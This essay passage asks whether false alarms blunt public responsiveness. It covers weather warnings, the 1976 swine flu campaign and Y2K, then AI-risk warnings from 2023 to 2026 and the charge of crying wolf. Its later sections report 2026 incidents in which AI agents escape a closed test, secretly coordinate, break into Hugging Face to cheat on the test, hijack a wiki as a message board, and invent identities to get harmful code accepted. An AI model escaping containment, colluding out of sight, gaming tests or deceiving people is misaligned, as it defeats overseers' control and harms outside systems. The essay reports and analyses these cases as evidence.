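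Lim and colleagues later listed this experiment as evidence against a false-alarm effect, while Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, listed it as evidence for one. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues also ran their own experiment, a game in which people in Britain paid to protect themselves against bad seasons. They randomly assigned participants to forecasts of different quality. By design, about 28 per cent of warnings were false in the most accurate version and 57 per cent in the version with the most false alarms. People who had seen more false alarms spent less on protection after a warning, but this effect was small compared with the effect of the probability in the forecast.

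LeClerc and Joslyn had similarly found that telling students the chance of frost improved their decisions more than cutting false alarms did. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, another experiment with forecasts, found that recommending action without giving probabilities worked less well than giving them, because the recommendations sounded falsely certain.

False alarms probably make people somewhat less responsive, but the casualty figures are too indirect to show that the effect is as large as Simmons and Sutter suggest. It is also uncertain how far this applies to a disaster that has never happened, since people who ignore a tornado siren still know that tornadoes exist.

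### The 1976 swine flu campaign

Early in 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of influenza. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) explains that it belonged to the same broad type as the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and that officials feared a repeat. On 13 February, the virologist Edwin Kilbourne warned in the *New York Times* of a possible pandemic. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, he recalls learning about the Fort Dix virus that same day. His article instead relied on the idea that pandemics arrive about every 11 years, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). That was a weak basis for a forecast, since the next pandemic didn't come until 2009.

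The government's advisers met on 10 March. Most of them put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but they didn't discuss the figures openly. The government then set out to vaccinate almost the whole population. The virus did not spread beyond Fort Dix, but vaccination began in October. Officials stopped it in December after some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. *Vaccine Hesitancy* gives the risk as about one extra case per 100,000 people, which comes to roughly 400 cases.

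The warning was reasonable. The 1918 pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans, so even a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic a tenth as deadly meant more than 1,300 deaths on average. That justified making a vaccine, but injecting people after the virus had failed to spread for seven months is harder to justify. The government could have stored the vaccine and waited, which would have avoided the side effects. Kilbourne opposed waiting at the time and thirty years later still defended his position as the best reading of the science in an unprecedented situation.

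Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in January 1977, dismissed David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, and commissioned an inquiry. The resulting report, Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair*, suggested that future secretaries should make officials argue in probabilities, or at least ask them what evidence would change their plan. One adviser had asked Sencer that question in 1976.

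The vaccine did not prevent a pandemic, because the virus had stopped spreading long before anyone was vaccinated. The campaign therefore counts as a false alarm, though advisers who put the chance of a pandemic at 2 to 20 per cent had not expected one. The campaign clearly led to backlash. Critics called it a fiasco, and a description of Neustadt and Fineberg's book mentions "a progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities". How much of that loss came from the false alarm is unclear, since delays, legal disputes and side effects also damaged the programme. Unlike most promoters of the four research programmes, Sencer lost his job within about a year of giving his advice.

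### The year-2000 computer bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power stations and hospitals could fail on 1 January 2000. Unlike most warnings, this one had an exact date, and governments and companies acted on it. By common estimates, they spent more than $300 billion worldwide on repairs. Very little went wrong on the day, and many people concluded that the warning had been a hoax.

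The best argument that the Y2K repairs didn't prevent a disaster is that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less to prepare and also had few serious failures. But the comparison is imperfect because some of the less prepared countries relied less on old computers. Software companies had already corrected products they sold worldwide, so an Italian bank could benefit from repairs that American customers had demanded.

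Some of the faults that engineers missed caused harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer got pregnant women's ages wrong, and more than 150 of them received incorrect Down's syndrome screening results. Before 2000, programmers had also found many similar faults by setting test computers' clocks forward, and had fixed them. Those tests are stronger evidence for the danger than the quiet New Year is against it. They don't show that every repair was worth its cost, and the experience of Italy and Russia suggests that some organisations could have waited for minor systems to fail before fixing them.

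## AI risk warnings from 2023 to 2026 and the charge of crying wolf

In her July 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor accused people in her own field of exaggerating how soon AI would match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Taylor had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. She described an organisation that thought such AI would probably arrive within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, because publishing them might help someone build it sooner. A colleague of hers admired this as a lie that nobody could disprove.

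She compared predictions that powerful AI is near with the fundraising around Japan's Fifth Generation project, when some American computer scientists overstated a foreign threat to win government support. She argued that researchers who say powerful AI is near attract money and attention, while those who think it is far off have less reason to speak up.

Scott Alexander replied that an honest person with an unconscious bias isn't running a scam. Most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits or universities, so he could infer little about them from a company's motives for exaggerating. He also pointed out that people with short timelines had the opposite complaint, that they couldn't speak freely without being called alarmists.

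Alexander was right about the word "scam", though a claim can go beyond the evidence without anyone lying. His point about nonprofits is weaker, since a charity that depends on donations also gains if its donors think time is short. Taylor's argument also has a gap, because a motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. The 20-year forecast she attacked runs until 2039, and AI has advanced faster since her essay than most forecasters then expected.

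Famous scientists and company heads signed public warnings about AI in 2023. Soon afterwards, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about AI discuss strategy, wrote that this success might have come too early. The contributor guessed that AI capable of threatening humanity was 15 to 40 years away. If so, by 2028 people would have seen the benefits of AI and some ordinary harms but nothing close to extinction, and the "2023 furore" would look "a bit silly". Politicians who had embarrassed themselves once would be harder to persuade again, even though the real danger might be just beginning. The contributor advised advocates to say plainly that nobody knew when the danger would come and that it could well be more than a decade away.

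One reader answered that even if progress were slow, AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that nobody would mock the warnings of 2023. The contributor agreed that this was plausible, even likely. Another reader disagreed with both, and thought that people who used AI every day without coming to harm would see it as a useful product and blame the "doomers" for holding it back.

### What the 2023 statements predicted

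In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. They did not predict that GPT-4 or its successor would cause a catastrophe, or that a disaster would happen within six months.

In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no date or probability and proposed no policy.

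Nobody can therefore say that either statement has failed. But the request for an immediate pause implied that the next few systems might be dangerous enough to justify waiting. Companies then trained and sold much more powerful systems, and no catastrophe followed. Signatories who thought the next generation of models was likely to cause disaster should now be less confident in that judgement, but the outcome is only weak evidence against an estimate of 1 per cent.

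Individuals made stronger claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Taylor had worked, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. Nobody has built such an AI, so his forecast has not been tested. He has repeatedly refused to say when it might happen, which makes it hard to tell whether he is wrong. Hinton did give dates. In 2023 he expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, which meant between 2028 and 2043. Critics who accused him of crying wolf within months of his warning did so years before that period began.

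### An informal search for failed predictions

At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. Shortly afterwards, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum looked for failed predictions. The contributor checked several published accusations of crying wolf, and none cited one. An appeal on Twitter for examples also produced no prediction that was both specific and since proved false.

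It did produce some embarrassing proposals for regulation. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, had recommended strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to pause or withdraw any that they couldn't show to be trustworthy. A common rule of thumb shows how low the bottom of that range was:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data

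Meta's largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Anyone could already download it when The Future Society published its report. Even GPT-3, from 2020, had used about three times the lower limit.

The contributor called this a mistake but correctly insisted that a proposal to regulate is not a prediction. One reader added that many such thresholds would have triggered lesser duties, such as legal liability, rather than a ban. Another quoted a blogger's complaint that critics were accusing people of crying wolf when they had only suggested posting a boy to watch the sheep. Still, someone who wants costly checks on a model presumably thinks there is a real chance it is dangerous. If it turns out to be harmless, as Llama 2 did, others may reasonably give less weight to the next threshold that person proposes.

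The clearest case of crying wolf involved StopAI, a protest group. Someone told the contributor that StopAI had once warned on its website that any model trained with more than 10²³ operations risked sudden extinction, had demanded that companies delete all such models, and had later dropped the claim. The contributor found this believable but couldn't confirm it, and asked readers not to judge a whole movement by its fringe.

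The audit was very informal. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal, and most of the contributor's followers already shared the concern about AI. Failed predictions in old podcasts or on deleted web pages would have been easy to miss. A fairer search would take a fixed list of prominent advocates, collect every dated statement they had made, and have people on both sides of the argument grade the statements. The audit is decent evidence that critics had not checked their claim, but only weak evidence that no failed predictions existed.

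The contributor also said it would be fair to accuse the movement of crying wolf if AI capable of taking power from humanity hadn't appeared within ten years, at most. To reduce the damage, the contributor wanted advocates to stress their uncertainty. One reader thought this would fail because politicians don't act urgently on hedged advice. This reader put the chance of doom at about 90 per cent and was willing to look foolish if it didn't happen. Someone that confident loses little by speaking bluntly, but advocates who put the chance at 5 per cent would share the embarrassment if the warnings proved wrong.

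### How the dated forecasts moved

Some advocates did publish dates, and the best known came from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems outperform the best human programmers by March 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. The group regarded 2027 as a leading possibility, but Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 and some of his colleagues' were later. (A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.) Many readers will remember the date in the title but not these qualifications.

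The group then pushed its dates back. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and gave "around 2030" as his estimate. At the end of the year the group published a new model, in which the full automation of coding came a few years later than in its old one.

Early in 2026 the *AI 2027* forecasters graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on what they could measure had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the less quantifiable predictions were on track. At that pace, the March 2027 milestone would arrive in early 2028, about 35 months after the scenario came out instead of 23. In April 2026 they moved their estimates earlier again because they had concluded that the length of the tasks AI could complete was growing faster than they had assumed.

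Publishing such a grade is unusual. Nobody at DARPA published one for the Strategic Computing time lines, and the National Cancer Institute's critics had to publish one because the institute did not. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they published those predictions in enough detail for others to grade them too.

On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the expected date of the first general AI system moved in both directions. In 2020, users expected it in roughly 50 years. Their median forecast was 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026. The date was still decades closer than it had been in 2020, but it had slipped by more than a year since the end of 2024 and so remained about six years away.

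When forecasters keep pushing back a predicted date, people may suspect that they always will. In 2025 a contributor to LessWrong, another forum for discussing AI risk, argued that the community's strategy for about two decades had been to frighten people into giving money or changing careers. The contributor proposed that everyone agree in advance to reconsider in 2028 if the risk looked much the same by then.

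One reader replied with an example about self-driving cars. Suppose forecasters in 2025 expect most new cars to drive themselves by 2027, and in 2028 they expect it by 2030. The reader said that this is one missed forecast, and hardly enough reason to bet your savings against 2030. Another reader recalled that the developers of the cryptocurrency Ethereum had postponed a major change for years. In June 2022 that reader's brother bet that the change would take at least two more years, and it happened that September.

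These are good reasons not to conclude in 2028 that the danger is imaginary, but they don't weaken the case for a review. Agreeing on a date beforehand makes a failed prediction harder to explain away. The main difficulty with the proposal is deciding what "much the same" means. The events of 2026 made that harder, because a good deal had happened by then, but no catastrophe had.

### From a slump to the incidents of 2026

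The charge of crying wolf was probably most persuasive in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people that August, and David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. In December *MIT Technology Review* ran a set of articles titled "Hype Correction". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces one of them, which began, "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer." In it, Hinton, Kokotajlo and others explained why they were still worried. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, feared that colleagues who had given early dates were setting themselves up for a boy-who-cried-wolf moment when 2027 passed.

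The mood changed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had got out of a closed test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The nonprofit METR investigated without payment from OpenAI. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes one of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, who had expected a few agents to be involved. She found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had worked out how to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them worked together on the attack to try to cheat on the test.

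Anthropic then reported four cases in which its agents had broken into outside systems, and Meta reported one, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. OpenAI admitted that its agents had also taken over an old German wiki and used it as a message board. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its own tests had invented identities to persuade a real programmer to accept harmful code.

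### Were the warnings borne out?

The Nation's writer compared the disclosures to cockroaches, which seldom turn up alone. Cotra wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She doubted there would be another warning this clear, because a later group of agents might be better at hiding what it did.

The incidents support part of the advocates' argument. For years they had argued that an AI system might pursue a goal in ways its makers never intended, by deceiving people and getting around restrictions. By 2026 this had happened at several companies, outside laboratory exercises, though sceptics had often called the idea science fiction.

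The incidents provide much less support for the claim that AI will kill everyone. Amodei acknowledged in an essay of 12 September that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He argued that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe, which is reasonable but still a forecast. Cotra's "50%" is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how difficult the remaining half would be. Agents that can break into a company may still be far from able to stop people from switching them off.

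Some critics prefer to blame the tests. Techdirt's writer thinks the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats software like a person and hides more important issues. He still takes the incidents seriously, and his headline mentions researchers' growing calls for a slowdown. AgenPress' *Dario Amodei (CEO di Anthropic): "L'Intelligenza Artificiale potrebbe controllare Internet* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that its models had reached the real internet because staff had misconfigured security tests, and that each case involved a single agent with no coordination.

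If engineers tell a model to break into a practice computer but accidentally connect it to a real one, the model may do exactly what they asked to the wrong target. This kind of faulty test is a weaker explanation for the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not asked its agents to attack. Weak barriers let those agents out, but they don't explain why hundreds of them then cooperated on the break-in. A series of badly configured tests is also evidence for advocates' claim that companies can't reliably contain their own systems.

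### Do companies profit from alarm?

Other critics think the warnings are advertising. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls this "doom trolling" and argues that companies describe their models as dangerous to convince investors that the models are powerful. The linguist Emily Bender made a similar argument in 2023. Large sums are at stake. The Nation reported in September that Anthropic was expected to go public at a valuation of about $2 trillion.

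An older version of the charge appears in CMSWire's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, where the AI researcher Andrew Ng accuses large companies of spreading fear of extinction because they don't want to compete with free, open models. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, made the milder claim that worried advocates might be helping those companies by accident. Big companies can more easily afford heavy regulation.

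Ng accuses AI companies of doing roughly what Thomas Edison did in the 1880s, when he sold direct current and frightened the public about alternating current, his rival's product. Newport's theory is stranger, because it requires a company to gain by frightening people about its own product. That could work on investors, but it may also attract regulators and put off customers.

Neither theory explains the accusation by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He insisted that he was not part of a marketing stunt. The Nation also notes that outside investigators, not the companies, uncovered many of the hacking incidents. A company that wanted to advertise its agents' powers would presumably have announced them itself.

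Amodei's position is more mixed. Along with his warning, he asked the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous access like that of its employees, which would place some burden on the company. But Anthropic was already among the leaders, and an industry-wide slowdown could help it stay there. The Nation complained that most of his proposals were voluntary.

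Taylor's original concern applies better to the organisations that depend on donations. Alarm about AI helped Resolution win its grant, and the field of safety research has grown as people became more afraid. Its members may still be sincere. Robert Cooper admitted to using a Japanese threat he didn't believe in, but no one in AI safety has made a comparable admission. Coxon said that senior people in the industry express more fear in private than to the press.

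### How the public and governments responded

If earlier warnings had made people stop listening, concern about AI should have fallen, but it has risen. The Nation cites a Pew survey in which 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2026, up from 37 per cent in 2021. The incidents of 2026 didn't cause this increase, because Pew had already found 52 per cent in August 2023, up from 38 per cent in December 2022, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Concern has stayed near that level since. The survey question is also about the growing use of AI in daily life, so someone worried about their job or their children's homework would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

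The poll therefore doesn't show a false-alarm effect, but it can't rule one out. Without the 2023 warnings, the incidents might have alarmed people more, or people might have seen them as ordinary security failures.

Politicians were still willing to listen. In September Hinton privately briefed members of the US Congress and called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl". Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* describes two proposals then before Congress. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wanted to require developers to be able to slow, pause or shut down dangerous systems. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until there were safety rules. Neither had become law when the House left for the midterm elections, and AI legislation had stalled in the Senate.

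On 13 November the leaders of the European Union's member states met in Dublin for their first discussion devoted to AI, with Hinton as one of two invited speakers. According to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026), they discussed jobs, democracy, international cooperation on safety, and how to make Europe less dependent on foreign models. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, said they would return to the subject on 5 February 2027. Freedom Bunker's *That’s Terrifying* (2026), a repost from the website ZeroHedge, says that most of them had come to talk about catching up with the United States and China.

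Hinton has put the chance that AI escapes control and wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chip maker Nvidia, said in September that a figure of 10 per cent was "not grounded on science". Huang has a commercial interest in the question, but there is no agreed method for calculating such a number.

### The new dated warnings

In the autumn of 2026, several people put dates on their warnings, as critics had long asked them to do. Journalists often shortened those warnings in ways that will affect how they are judged when the dates arrive.

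Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes in full Amodei's "worry" that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", meaning a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the damage could grow if AI became more powerful without safeguards. He didn't predict that agents would use this capability.

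On the same day, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarised this as a warning that swarms could take over the internet "as soon as six months from now", which is accurate but omits the later date. Daily Pakistan's *'AI Could Take Over Internet in Just 6 Months'* (2026) also omitted it, but did report Amodei's remark that nobody should "panic today". Readers of either article could reasonably expect something to have happened by March 2027.

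NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) reports that when asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He was estimating when it would become too late to prevent a disaster, which could itself come much later.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September, went further in a lecture in Toronto on 9 November. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months". Two days later, Hinton said he had been telling people AI might become smarter than humans within ten years, and that he found it terrifying to hear Christiano talk about 18 months.

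| Speaker | Claim | Window closes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 12 September 2026 | A swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet in 6 to 12 months | March to September 2027 | Development continues at full speed, but independent tests in September 2027 find agents nowhere near capable of it |
| Hinton, September 2026 | Lawmakers have about a year to act | Late 2027 | Lawmakers wait until 2028 or later, and the rules they pass still work |
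| Christiano, 9 November 2026 | Meaningful risk of AI takeover in 6 to 12 months, high risk within three years | November 2027 and November 2029 | Quiet years, by an amount that depends on what "high" means |
| Hinton, reporting Christiano, 11 November 2026 | AI might become smarter than people within 18 months | May 2028 | AI is still clearly worse than people at many kinds of intellectual work |
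| Coxon, September 2026 | People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Testable now | An anonymous survey of AI researchers at the leading companies finds that few believe it |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | More than a 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade | September 2036 | Ten quiet years, though only slightly |

Amodei's claim is the easiest to check without waiting for a disaster, because evaluators can measure agents' abilities on a closed network. But he made it to persuade companies to slow down, and Altman publicly agreed that they should. If they do slow down, and agents are still too weak to take over the internet in September 2027, Amodei can say people listened. To judge him fairly, someone will need to record how much development slowed.

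Christiano's claim is harder to judge because he gave no number and could choose one afterwards. A listener might start out thinking that his estimate and no risk at all are equally likely. If "high risk" means 20 per cent, three years without a takeover should lower the listener's belief in the estimate from 50 per cent to 44. If it means 70 per cent, belief should fall to 23.

The public may also blame the wrong person for a failed prediction. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, a Romanian report that draws on the *Telegraph*, credits Hinton in its headline with the warning that AI could take over the world in three years. NTV's Turkish headline does much the same. Both articles quote Christiano as the source further down, but Hinton is far more famous. If November 2029 passes without an AI takeover, many people will probably remember the warning as Hinton's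 mistake.
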